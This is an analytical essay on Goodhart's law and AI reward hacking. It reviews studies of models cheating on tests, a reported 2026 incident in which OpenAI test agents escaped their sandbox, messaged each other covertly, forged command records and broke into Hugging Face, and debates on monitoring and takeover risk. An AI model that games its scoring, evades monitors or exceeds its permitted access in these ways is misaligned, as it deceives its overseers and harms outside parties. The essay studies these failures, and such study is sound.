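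*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the severity of Goodhart's law depends on the error's "tail", meaning how often extremely large errors occur. Daily temperatures have a light tail because a day 50 degrees hotter than average practically never happens, while insurance losses have a heavy tail because one hurricane can cost more than years of ordinary claims.

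Majka and El-Mhamdi write the proxy as *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is the goal and ξ is the error. They ask how much of the goal to expect when the proxy is above some very high threshold *m*. If *G* and ξ both follow light-tailed normal distributions, and *G* varies more than ξ, the answer is approximately

*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*),

where *a* is the variance of *G*, *b* is the variance of ξ, and *c* is their covariance, which measures how far they move together. With *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, this is 0.8*m*, so every 10 extra points on the proxy bring about 8 points of real value. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart. Among the very highest scorers, the proxy hardly predicts which is best, but pushing harder still helps.

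Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct an example with a heavy-tailed error in which large errors coincide with low values of the goal. In this example, a very high score nearly always comes from a huge error, and the expected value of the goal falls towards its minimum as the score rises. Which kind of error real scores have is an empirical question, and they say it needs more study.

Without the gun, the office score is slightly wrong about many things, such as how much a late answer matters. The gun adds one action for which the score's error is as large as the value of a human life. Testing the calculator on a thousand ordinary sums would reveal the small errors but not the large one.

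### "It would know what we meant"

So far, the system has kept raising its score even when the result was absurd. Some critics don't believe a powerful AI would do this, because they think a system clever enough to be dangerous would surely know what its designers meant.

Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, criticises a story in which an AI meant to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He quotes an earlier version of the objection, which Bill Hibbard made in 2006 to a story about an AI that learns to value smiles and fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard pointed out that this AI is supposedly intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued similarly in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), doubting that an AI could be brilliant enough to rewire brains and still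 cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings.

Loosemore goes further than Hibbard and claims that such an AI would contradict itself. A superintelligent system would know that its reasoning can go wrong and that programmers make mistakes, and it would hear its programmers protesting that the dopamine plan was one of those mistakes. To carry out the plan anyway, it would have to treat its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they aren't. Loosemore thinks such a system would have made similar mistakes throughout its development and so would never have become superintelligent.

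Loosemore also proposes a safeguard, "checking code" that compares the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who came up with the smiley-face story, had considered the same idea but worried that the AI might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to check its plans with the programmers would rewire their brains without first asking permission. That is a good question, but the answer depends on whether the check covers every action or only those the AI classes as plans.

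The standard reply to the objection is that the AI might know what we meant and not care. Stuart Armstrong makes it in *The idiot savant AI isn't an idiot*, the post about the foreman and the paperclip factory. A commenter under Loosemore's essay put this more precisely. Suppose the programmers write a rule for benevolence, B001, but what they really want is B002. The AI may be well aware of this. But why would a machine built to maximise B001 change itself to maximise B002? (Loosemore answered that this merely restated the position he had refuted.)

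I think the commenter is right that there is no contradiction. An AI can maximise B001 without being wrong about any fact, including the fact that its programmers made a mistake. Loosemore's better point is that designers don't have to build a machine that puts one literal rule above everything else. Armstrong allows for this by making an exception for an AI that its builders have successfully programmed to "do what I mean", but he considers that basically the whole challenge.

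His commenters argued about how hard it would be. One suggested having the AI model its creators' psychology and discard any plan the model predicted they would reject. Someone replied that a person looking for loopholes could follow such an instruction to the letter and still do something completely different. Another commenter listed some of what "get some chocolate" leaves unsaid: don't spend a fortune, don't kill anyone, and perhaps mention the diet.

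### Two tests

Loosemore's contradiction can't arise in the calculator, because it has no beliefs about what the employer meant or about its own fallibility. Armstrong's reply isn't needed either, because the calculator has no knowledge to disregard. But Loosemore and Hibbard were writing about machines that could overpower humanity, and this one can hurt only people within range of its gun. The calculator shows that a score can lead to a killing even when the machine understands nothing, but this doesn't bear on their argument about superintelligence.

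A language model is a harder test because it understands instructions well. Suppose an employer connects one to the gun and tells it, in plain English, to answer as large a share of questions as possible within a second. It would very probably recognise that nobody wants the engineer dead, and leave the gun alone. One of Armstrong's commenters wrote that nobody yet knew how to translate "likely meaning" into computer code. Programmers still can't write rules for working out what someone probably means, but language models have learned a lot about it from text. The objection has therefore become much stronger with respect to instructions.

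A model reads an instruction and can interpret it sensibly, but it may never see its training score. The developers' software uses the score to adjust the model so that behavior that scored well becomes more likely. If the employer trained the model on the office score in a simulation with a gun, attempts in which the engineer disappeared would score 1.0, and training would reinforce whatever the model had done in them. The model might still be able to explain that nobody wanted this.

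*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* describes a milder case that has already occurred. Some coding models rewrite the tests meant to check their code. They are able to leave the tests alone, but their training rewarded them for making tests pass. When asked, some models have even answered correctly that users wouldn't want this, which fits Armstrong's reply better than Pinker's objection.

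The same post gives the hypothetical example of a military drone that shoots a child. The drone might be unable to aim, or it might have learned to shoot anyone in a hat because all the soldiers in its training data wore hats. The post considers the drone that can't aim much safer, because it kills people only by chance. That may be too generous, since MCAS contributed to 346 deaths without targeting anyone. But better aim would fix the first drone and make the second one deadlier, so greater ability isn't a general cure.

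Developers can also have a language model grade the answers, so that the score draws on the model's understanding. A competent grader would give shooting the engineer a very low mark, so this is a version of Loosemore's checking code. It removes the crudest errors, but the grader is still a proxy. Wahi reports that in a working product, an automatic change to a model's instructions raised its pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had picked up vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but it was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

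## Unintended means: how systems find them and how often

Shooting the engineer would get a higher office score than leaving him alone, but the calculator can't act on this until it finds out that firing the gun gets rid of him. It could find out by firing and recording how its score changes, or by predicting the effect in advance. Trial and error usually gives the people in the room some warning, but prediction may give them none.

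### How a system discovers the gun

A system can fire a gun only if firing is among the actions available to it. A chess engine might win more games if it could shoot its opponents, but it can only choose chess moves. A faster computer helps it choose better moves but doesn't give it any other actions. A language model that plays chess by typing commands into a computer has many more options, including some that aren't chess moves.

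Trial and error needs no understanding, but it can take a long time. Suppose the calculator tries a random action once in every 100 turns. If it has three actions to pick from, its first shot comes after 300 turns on average. With a million actions, it comes after 100 million turns. Sequences of actions are harder still. If firing takes five particular steps in a row, with 100 options at each step, a random attempt succeeds once in

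100 × 100 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 10 billion

tries. So blind search finds short tricks and practically never finds long ones, unless the score also rewards some of the steps along the way.

A system that knows enough about the world to predict what firing the gun would do can skip the trial and error, and it can put together a five-step plan without attempting billions of useless ones. Unlike a calculator, a language model has plenty of this knowledge.

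Benson (2018), in *The Case of the Murderous AI*, describes a program that shut down the computer it was practising on. Branavan, his office-mate when he was a PhD student, had built the program to read computer manuals and learn to follow them by trial and error. Branavan left it practising each evening, and on some mornings he found the computer switched off. He suspected the cleaners, and then a bug. One day he saw the program move the mouse pointer to the Start menu, choose "Shutdown" and click "Confirm".

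Benson jokingly calls this murder, but shutting down didn't raise the program's score. In his illustration, the program estimates that it will get 20 points for opening the printer folder, 10 for copying a file and none for shaking the mouse. It has no estimate for shutting down, because each time it tried that, it stopped running before it could record the result. It therefore couldn't learn that shutting down was a mistake, and kept trying it. The calculator with a gun, by contrast, would still be running after it shot the engineer, so it would learn from the shot and repeat it.

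Branavan solved the problem with one line of code that removed shutdown confirmation from the program's action space. He knew to do this because the program had kept shutting down the computer until he caught it. Blind trials tend to give this kind of warning. A calculator that picks actions at random will sometimes fire its gun while the engineer is away, and people will probably unplug a gun that goes off for no reason, though the first shot may already have hit someone.

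A calculator with foresight might answer thousands of sums without touching the gun, then shoot the engineer the first time it predicts that doing so would help it reach its goal. Until then, it would behave exactly like a safe calculator. Practice in a simulation can have a similar effect, because the calculator does its blind trial and error where it harms nobody and perhaps goes unobserved.

The best-known story of a machine finding an unintended means is the "rogue AI drone", which was only a thought experiment. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's blog post about his talk described a simulated test in which a drone killed its operator for trying to override its mission. The society later said that Hamilton "misspoke", according to Business & Human Rights Resource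 Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023). Its correction, quoted in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*, said that the idea came from outside the military and that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, even in simulation.

Hamilton said nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. It is plausible only if the drone can aim at its operator and can either learn or predict that his orders stop when he dies. For a drone to learn this in a simulation, a programmer would have had to include an operator who could be killed, and so would already have thought of much of the story.

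### Cheating in tests

Language models can combine trial and error with foresight. Much of their training is trial and error, which may teach them to look for shortcuts in general. They can then use their knowledge of computers to predict which shortcut will work on a task they have never seen. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) supports this explanation. Models get no reward for a high score on METR's tests, so METR takes their cheating there as evidence of a habit learned in training.

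In 2025 Palisade Research told language models to beat a chess engine and reported that some of them gamed the task. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a LessWrong post, tested five models on an adaptation of that task and three other scenarios. OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to. The exact ranking is somewhat uncertain because the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was also one of the models tested.

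METR's 2025 report covers more realistic work in programming and AI research. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program whose output the scoring software would compare with a known correct answer. Its program searched the computer's memory for that answer and returned it. The program also disabled part of the timing, so it seemed to finish almost instantly.

On one large set of tasks, METR caught o3 cheating in 0.7% of runs. On another set, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30%, and on one task o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests the rate was higher in the second set because the model could read the whole scoring program, though those tasks may also have been harder. If METR is right, how often a system cheats depends heavily on how easily it can see a way to do so. The true rates may be higher, because each of METR's two detection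 methods missed cases that the other found.

METR then asked o3 whether its plan for the fast program followed the user's intention. o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it reliably answered that its conduct was fine, so it doesn't always identify cheating. But the ten answers are strong evidence against the objection that a clever system would do what people meant. METR contrasts o3 with an older program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. That program also cheated, but it had no general knowledge to work out its designers' intentions from.

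People rarely cheat in this way on the same tasks, even though METR pays them more for higher scores. METR knows of only one person who did. (People have simpler options, such as starting the clock late, and a few of them have used those.)

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for the same behaviour outside programming. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, the model played a salesperson short of its quota, and could reach it by recording an invalid sale. In another, the model had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing, and could pass an automatic check by making up a summary. Every model they tested cheated at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 cheated most and the two Claude models least.

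Their customer-service setting closely resembles the office score. The model had to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. A model that leaves out the link for angry customers raises its average rating without helping anyone, much as the calculator raises its score by getting rid of the engineer. Nobody is harmed in this case, but the model controls who can affect its score. The researchers measured how much more often a model left out the link for a rude customer than for a friendly one.

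Cheating also makes it harder to measure a system's capability. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimates the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the result depended on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

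| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out entirely | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As success | Over 270 | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of the estimates reliable, though other evidence led it to believe the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions. Anyone who judged GPT-5.6 Sol by its score alone could have greatly overestimated what it can do when it has to do the work.

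### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had asked them to. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent has to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The agents had been told to use only that flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

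Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The agents weren't supposed to communicate, and OpenAI ran each one separately, without free access to the internet. But some discovered that they could leave notes for each other in a shared store of software packages. They also used a weakness in the store to reach the internet, where they found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Using these details and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, they gained administrator-level access to one group of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

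METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

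OpenAI's technical report says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. However, they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring software would check their records and disqualify anyone who had obtained a flag improperly.

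METR's account is more convincing, because agents that already had the flags had little use for stolen answers. The two accounts also overlap. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, lists finding solutions to particular tasks among the agents' other reasons.

OpenAI wasn't running the check that the agents were trying to get around, so the agents could have received full marks by handing in the flags. Their mistake about the test didn't make them harmless, since it led hundreds of them to break into a real company.

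METR bases its finding about motive on the text the agents generated while deciding what to do. This is better evidence than the "confession" that an agent wrote after deleting PocketOS's database. But the text may not show everything that influenced the agents, and METR relied heavily on other AI agents to read it.

Seeking a high score also doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help other agents cheat. METR found that agents joined the attack partly out of a general tendency to help their "peers". OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks this habit spread to situations where the tool was switched off. The agents behaved more like systems with several habits that had been rewarded in training than like a calculator with one fixed score.

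### Would supervision be enough?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any of this calls for drastic measures. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control without technical breakthroughs. They expect its largest effects to take decades and controlling it to become a growing part of people's jobs. If they are right about the pace, a system's faults should show up in small tasks before anyone trusts it with large ones.

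Gyges (2026), writing four months after the break-in, argues more bluntly in *AI Isn't That Dangerous* that AI systems need electricity, hardware and constant maintenance from people, who can simply switch them off. He blames failures on people not paying attention, and says we should make companies watch what they are doing, as we do with airlines, pharmacists and banks. He counts one big incident in July and none since, which he credits to closer supervision. He also points out that the agents had been told to hack, and calls it "a reasonable mistake" that they hacked the wrong things.

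Sceptics can also object, with some justification, that most of the evidence comes from contrived tests. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues include a multiple-choice test in which the model learns beforehand which wrong answer will earn the most points, and a model might reasonably take that as permission to choose it. METR acknowledged in 2025 that a model may treat some tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. It considered the cheating it had seen fairly harmless, because the cheating was usually obvious and could cause serious damage only in rather artificial situations.

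The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to dismiss, since the victim was a real company. It required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent agents and missing safeguards, and OpenAI calls it an outlier. But similar behaviour had begun in more ordinary work. On 8 May an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. Although nobody had told the agent to hack anything, it tried to break through the software store to get online.

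METR found that the agents in the July attack recognised it as both unethical and outside their assigned tasks. They were mistaken about the scoring, not about whose computers they were allowed to enter, so "a reasonable mistake" does not describe the attack either.

The evidence better supports Gyges on inattention. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. By 26 May an internal team had noticed an agent using the message board and getting online without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. In early July the agents' activity overloaded the software store, and OpenAI took the store offline and repaired the weakness it had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents built a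 new message board.

Trial and error gives this kind of warning, in this case spread over two months. The managers responsible for security incidents didn't understand why the message board mattered, so the chance to switch everything off was of little use. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face made it public. The incident supports Gyges's claim that people could have prevented it by paying attention, but it also shows that a leading AI company can fail to pay attention.

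It is also hard to keep track of so many agents. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing to study some 1,300 extremely long agent records. They couldn't read them all, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents made errors, including overlooking a large amount of data. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied but couldn't rule this out.

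About 7% of the records also contained false entries, because the agents had found a way to appear to run one command while running another. METR saw only small, obvious tests of this method. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scoring software. But people were going to rely on the same records, so a successful forgery could have misled them too.

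The break-in wasn't an isolated case. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. So the argument that faults show up before a system gets much power has held so far. People may still not withhold that power once they see the faults, and OpenAI restarted the tests in July.

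### How much instructions and training help

Gyges also argues that AI now "pretty much does what people tell it to do", and that smarter systems are better at working out what people really want. The evidence on whether AI systems follow instructions is very mixed.

METR tried adding four different instructions to one of o3's tasks, with 20 runs for each. Telling the model not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 runs out of 20. (METR concedes that the model could probably tell this was made up.)

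Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had more success, perhaps because their instructions named the exact trick to avoid. These instructions reduced cheating almost to zero in the sales setting but helped much less in the programming settings. Outside a test, people often can't name the trick in advance because they haven't foreseen it.

Telling models they can skip tasks they can't do sometimes works better. When the researchers did this in the setting with the missing article, the rate of made-up summaries fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. The option had less effect on programming tasks, but the results suggest that impossible tasks cause some cheating that developers could easily avoid.

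The largest improvement comes from preliminary experiments OpenAI ran after the break-in. OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products could reduce the tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the records OpenAI tested. OpenAI knew exactly what it wanted to prevent when it ran these experiments, but if the results hold up, ordinary users face a much smaller risk than the July tests suggest.

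The wording of instructions may matter too, because a system that follows a rule only to avoid losing points is treating the rule as part of the scoring. The ExploitGym agents were clearly told to use only one flaw and warned that anything else would fail. They took the warning as a fact about the scoring and put enormous effort into making their cheating look legitimate.

Intelligence doesn't reliably prevent cheating either. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues let six models reason for longer before acting, and all six cheated slightly more often than when they reasoned briefly, though the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. If models cheated only because they hadn't thought hard enough about what people wanted, we would expect longer reasoning to reduce cheating.

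Training can raise or lower the rate of cheating. The same researchers compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and found that the models cheated 32% to 170% more often afterwards. The increase averaged about 300% in the programming settings and 43% elsewhere. Part of this reflects greater ability, since some of the models couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to cheat before this training. OpenAI found a more direct cause in its training records. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy it and received a reward. This kind of cheating became more common as training went on.

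Recent results show that high rates of cheating aren't inevitable. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so developers' choices probably make a large difference. These figures can't show how much OpenAI's models have improved since GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR used a different test for that model.

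A rate of 0.8% matters when a company runs tens of thousands of agents, because about 80 of every 10,000 would cheat if they met temptations like those in the test. The average can also understate the risk when agents share what they find instead of acting alone. At Hugging Face, a single agent found working login details and posted them for the others. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in.

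A low rate may also mean that a model has learned to hide its cheating. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they discourage cheating in general but also favour whatever cheating the monitor misses. METR therefore suggested in 2025 that developers should fix the scoring when they catch a model exploiting it, instead of punishing the model. A year later METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's crude cheating partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious tendencies. METR might worry more about a later model that hardly cheated. To tell whether such a model had become honest or just harder to catch, outside testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which they usually don't have.

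## Erratic performance: when it protects and when it harms

The agents that broke into Hugging Face made a basic mistake. They were trying to get around a check that nobody was running. Some sceptics find such mistakes reassuring and argue that a system that makes them would fail long before it did anything catastrophic.

Erratic performance tends to ruin long plans. But it gives very little protection against harms that need only one success, and it causes some of those harms.

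### Too flawed to take over

The sceptical argument is mostly about AI systems seizing power. All complex software has bugs and all people have flaws, so we should expect flaws in any AI. Developers remove the flaws that affect a system's ordinary work, but nobody tests whether software for running a paperclip factory can also deceive a government, so it will presumably stay bad at that. Seizing power would involve many such tasks, most of which a system can't practise beforehand. Weaker AIs would therefore try and fail long before any AI could succeed, and each failure would put people on their guard.

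Erratic performance may not prevent an AI takeover. A capable system may know its weaknesses and avoid plans that depend on them, or wait until it improves. Companies also want AI that can plan, negotiate, write software and run large organisations, and a takeover would need much the same skills. Even a failed attempt could still kill a great many people before anyone stopped it.

Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, bases a version of the argument on recent measurements. He considers several routes to a takeover, such as an AI secretly running a criminal business for months or years. All of them require the AI to be reliable enough to succeed, and he points out that reliability has improved much more slowly than capability. He thinks this gap protects us for now but doesn't expect it to last.

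Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is far less confident. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he sees a risk that an out-of-control swarm of AI models could overthrow a government as early as 2027. He thinks the break-in at Hugging Face followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. In his view, the agents mainly lacked the ambition to take over and a tendency to see people as obstacles. Skorburg's argument depends instead on a lack of reliability.

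### The same one per cent

Suppose a plan has *n* steps, an agent completes each step with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins everything. The plan succeeds with probability

*p*ⁿ.

With 100 steps at 99% each, this is only 37%.

Now suppose that a harm needs one success, and that each attempt has probability *q* of causing it. The chance that it happens at least once in *m* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ.

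With a 1% chance per attempt, the harm has a 95% chance of happening within 300 attempts.

| Steps or attempts | Every step succeeds, at 99% each | Harm happens at least once, at 1% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% |
| 300 | 5% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.996% |

The two percentages in each row add up to 100% because both columns describe an event with a 1% chance. In the middle column the event is a mistake that spoils the agent's plan, and in the last column it is the harm itself.

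The calculator with a gun belongs in the last column. If a badly placed wire fires the gun once in every 10,000 sums on average, it will more likely than not have fired within about 7,000 sums, which an office doing 1,000 a day reaches in a week. Nobody would call a calculator that works 99.99% of the time erratic, but this one would still put the people in the room in serious danger.

A long plan can also move into the last column if the agent can start again after failing. The 100-step plan works 37% of the time, so at least one of five attempts works about 90% of the time. The danger therefore depends heavily on the consequences of failure. Someone who guesses a password wrong can usually guess again, but someone who leads a failed coup rarely gets a second attempt.

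Test results can mislead for the same reason. Skorburg gives the example of a model that completes a task on 80% of attempts. Given four tries, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once and a 41% chance of succeeding every time. The first figure is the relevant one for a burglar, who needs only one success, and the second is relevant for an accountant, who has to get it right every time.

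In *AI's Reliability Gap*, Nathan Witkin complains that most analysts care more about what AI can do at its peak than about what it does on average. This is a good complaint about using AI for work, but someone who guards a computer network still has to worry about the peak, because one good attack may be enough.

### When the sums are wrong

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent, so one result doesn't help predict the next. Suppose instead that one calculator in 100 has a fault that fires the gun on every sum, while the other 99 never fire. A randomly chosen calculator then has a 1% chance of firing, whether it does one sum or 300. Doing one sum on each of 300 randomly chosen calculators brings the risk of at least one firing back to 95%.

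An agent might succeed at 99% of steps on average because it always manages 99 kinds of step and always fails at the hundredth. Any plan that avoids that kind will succeed, however long it is. A steady weakness is therefore poor protection against a system that can plan around it. An erratic weakness is harder to avoid because it could turn up at any step.

Some real failures do look erratic in this sense. Skorburg mentions a test that used real tax work. The top models had a success rate of 78% for a single attempt, which fell to 29% when they had to succeed five times in a row. A model that always solved the same 78% of tasks would have scored 78% both times. If each attempt at each task had its own 78% chance, five in a row would come out at

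0.78⁵ = 0.29,

which is just what the test found. (This assumes that the two figures describe the same model.)

Error correction can make a long plan much more likely to succeed. If an agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective failure rate drops from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the 100-step plan succeeds 90% of the time. Voting also helps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has practically no chance of completing 100 steps. If it works out every step five times and follows the majority, it gets each step right 99.1% of the time and completes the plan 42% of the time. This takes five times as much computing, and it works only if the five answers can be compared and their errors are independent.

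Some mistakes can't be repaired, however, because other people see them, and detection can then prevent harm. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of causing the harm and a 5% chance of alerting someone who permanently stops the attempts. The harm then comes before the alert only about 17% of the time, however long the attempts would otherwise have continued. If the chance of an alert is 0.1% instead, the harm comes first 91% of the time.

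The sceptical argument is strongest when failures are visible and somebody acts on them. At Hugging Face, failed attempts had few consequences for the agents, and OpenAI didn't act on its warnings in time.

### How reliable are current systems?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has simulated a 32-step attack on a computer network. AI completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, and in 6 of 10 in a later test.

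If all the steps were equally hard and one failure ended the run, these results would imply that the success rate per step rose from 96.3% to 98.4%. An increase of 2.1 percentage points per step would therefore have doubled the chance of completing the attack. An attack twice as long would succeed 9% of the time at the earlier rate and 36% at the later one.

An attacker who can try three times would get through at least once 66% of the time at the earlier rate and 94% at the later one. On a real network, though, the owner might notice the first attempt and lock the attacker out. And with only ten runs, a model with a true success rate of 45% could easily have produced either result.

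METR's time horizons can be read similarly. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete 11.3-hour tasks half the time. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work, the model would complete 3.6-hour tasks 80% of the time and tasks of about ten minutes 99% of the time. METR didn't consider its estimate reliable, and real tasks aren't so uniform, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises above 50%.

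*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) proposes twelve measures of reliability, separate from capability, based on four ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.

*Consistency* means doing the same thing when conditions are the same. If an agent succeeds at a task on a share *p* of its runs, its score for consistent outcomes on that task is

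(2*p* − 1)².

An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. On the car-wash question, GPT-5 was right in seven runs out of ten, which gives it a score of 0.16, while the 33 models that were wrong every time would score 1. Other measures compare the actions an agent takes on different runs, and how much time and money it uses.

*Robustness* is the share of its normal success rate that an agent keeps when conditions change. To test this, the researchers made tools fail, reordered data, and reworded requests, such as changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". *Predictability* is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results.

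*Safety*, in their narrow sense, depends on how often an agent breaks rules and how bad the consequences are:

1 − (probability of a violation × average severity).

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two sets of tasks. They found that gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, and that the leading developers' models were about equally reliable. They say research is most needed on consistency and predictability.

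These results support Skorburg, with two reservations. First, the paper came out in February 2026, well before GPT-6 Astra. Second, a small rise in the consistency score, which runs from 0 to 1, can greatly increase an agent's chance of finishing a long plan. If an agent's success rate on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, its consistency score rises only from 0.96 to 0.996, but its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. A developer could therefore close much of the gap Skorburg relies on with little change in the score.

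The safety formula has a similar weakness. An agent that causes a disaster (severity 1, the maximum) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks. Because averages can hide rare catastrophes, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score and treat any decline in it separately.

### Beating a stronger player

In the cases discussed so far, the system failed because of its own errors. A person might also beat a much stronger system, either by having more resources or by exploiting something the system is bad at. Chess and Go provide some evidence about both.

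The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, wanted to know how large a head start an amateur needs against Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If two players' ratings differ by *D* points, the weaker one's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

titotal puts himself at about 1,100 and Stockfish at 3,549, which gives him roughly one chance in 1.3 million. He then removed some of Stockfish's pieces before each game. By the usual count a full set is worth 39 points, including 9 for the queen.

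| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's advantage in material | His win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One rook | 14% | About 2% |
| Two bishops | 18% | About 50% |
| The queen | 30% | About 90% |

With an extra queen he played cautiously and exchanged pieces whenever he could, so that Stockfish soon had too little left to set traps with. With an extra rook he needed about 50 games to win one. A rook starts in the corner and usually becomes useful only late in the game, by which time Stockfish had won back most of his advantage. (He describes only four of the games with two bishops, so that figure is very rough.)

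titotal concludes that superior intelligence doesn't guarantee victory, and that humanity might beat a rogue AI if people discovered it early enough to use their larger resources. He admits that real conflicts differ from chess in ways that favour the more intelligent side, such as secrecy, new technology and the possibility of betrayal. One reader objected that a malevolent AI wouldn't reveal itself while it was weak. The rook games support this objection, because an advantage that can't get into play is worth very little.

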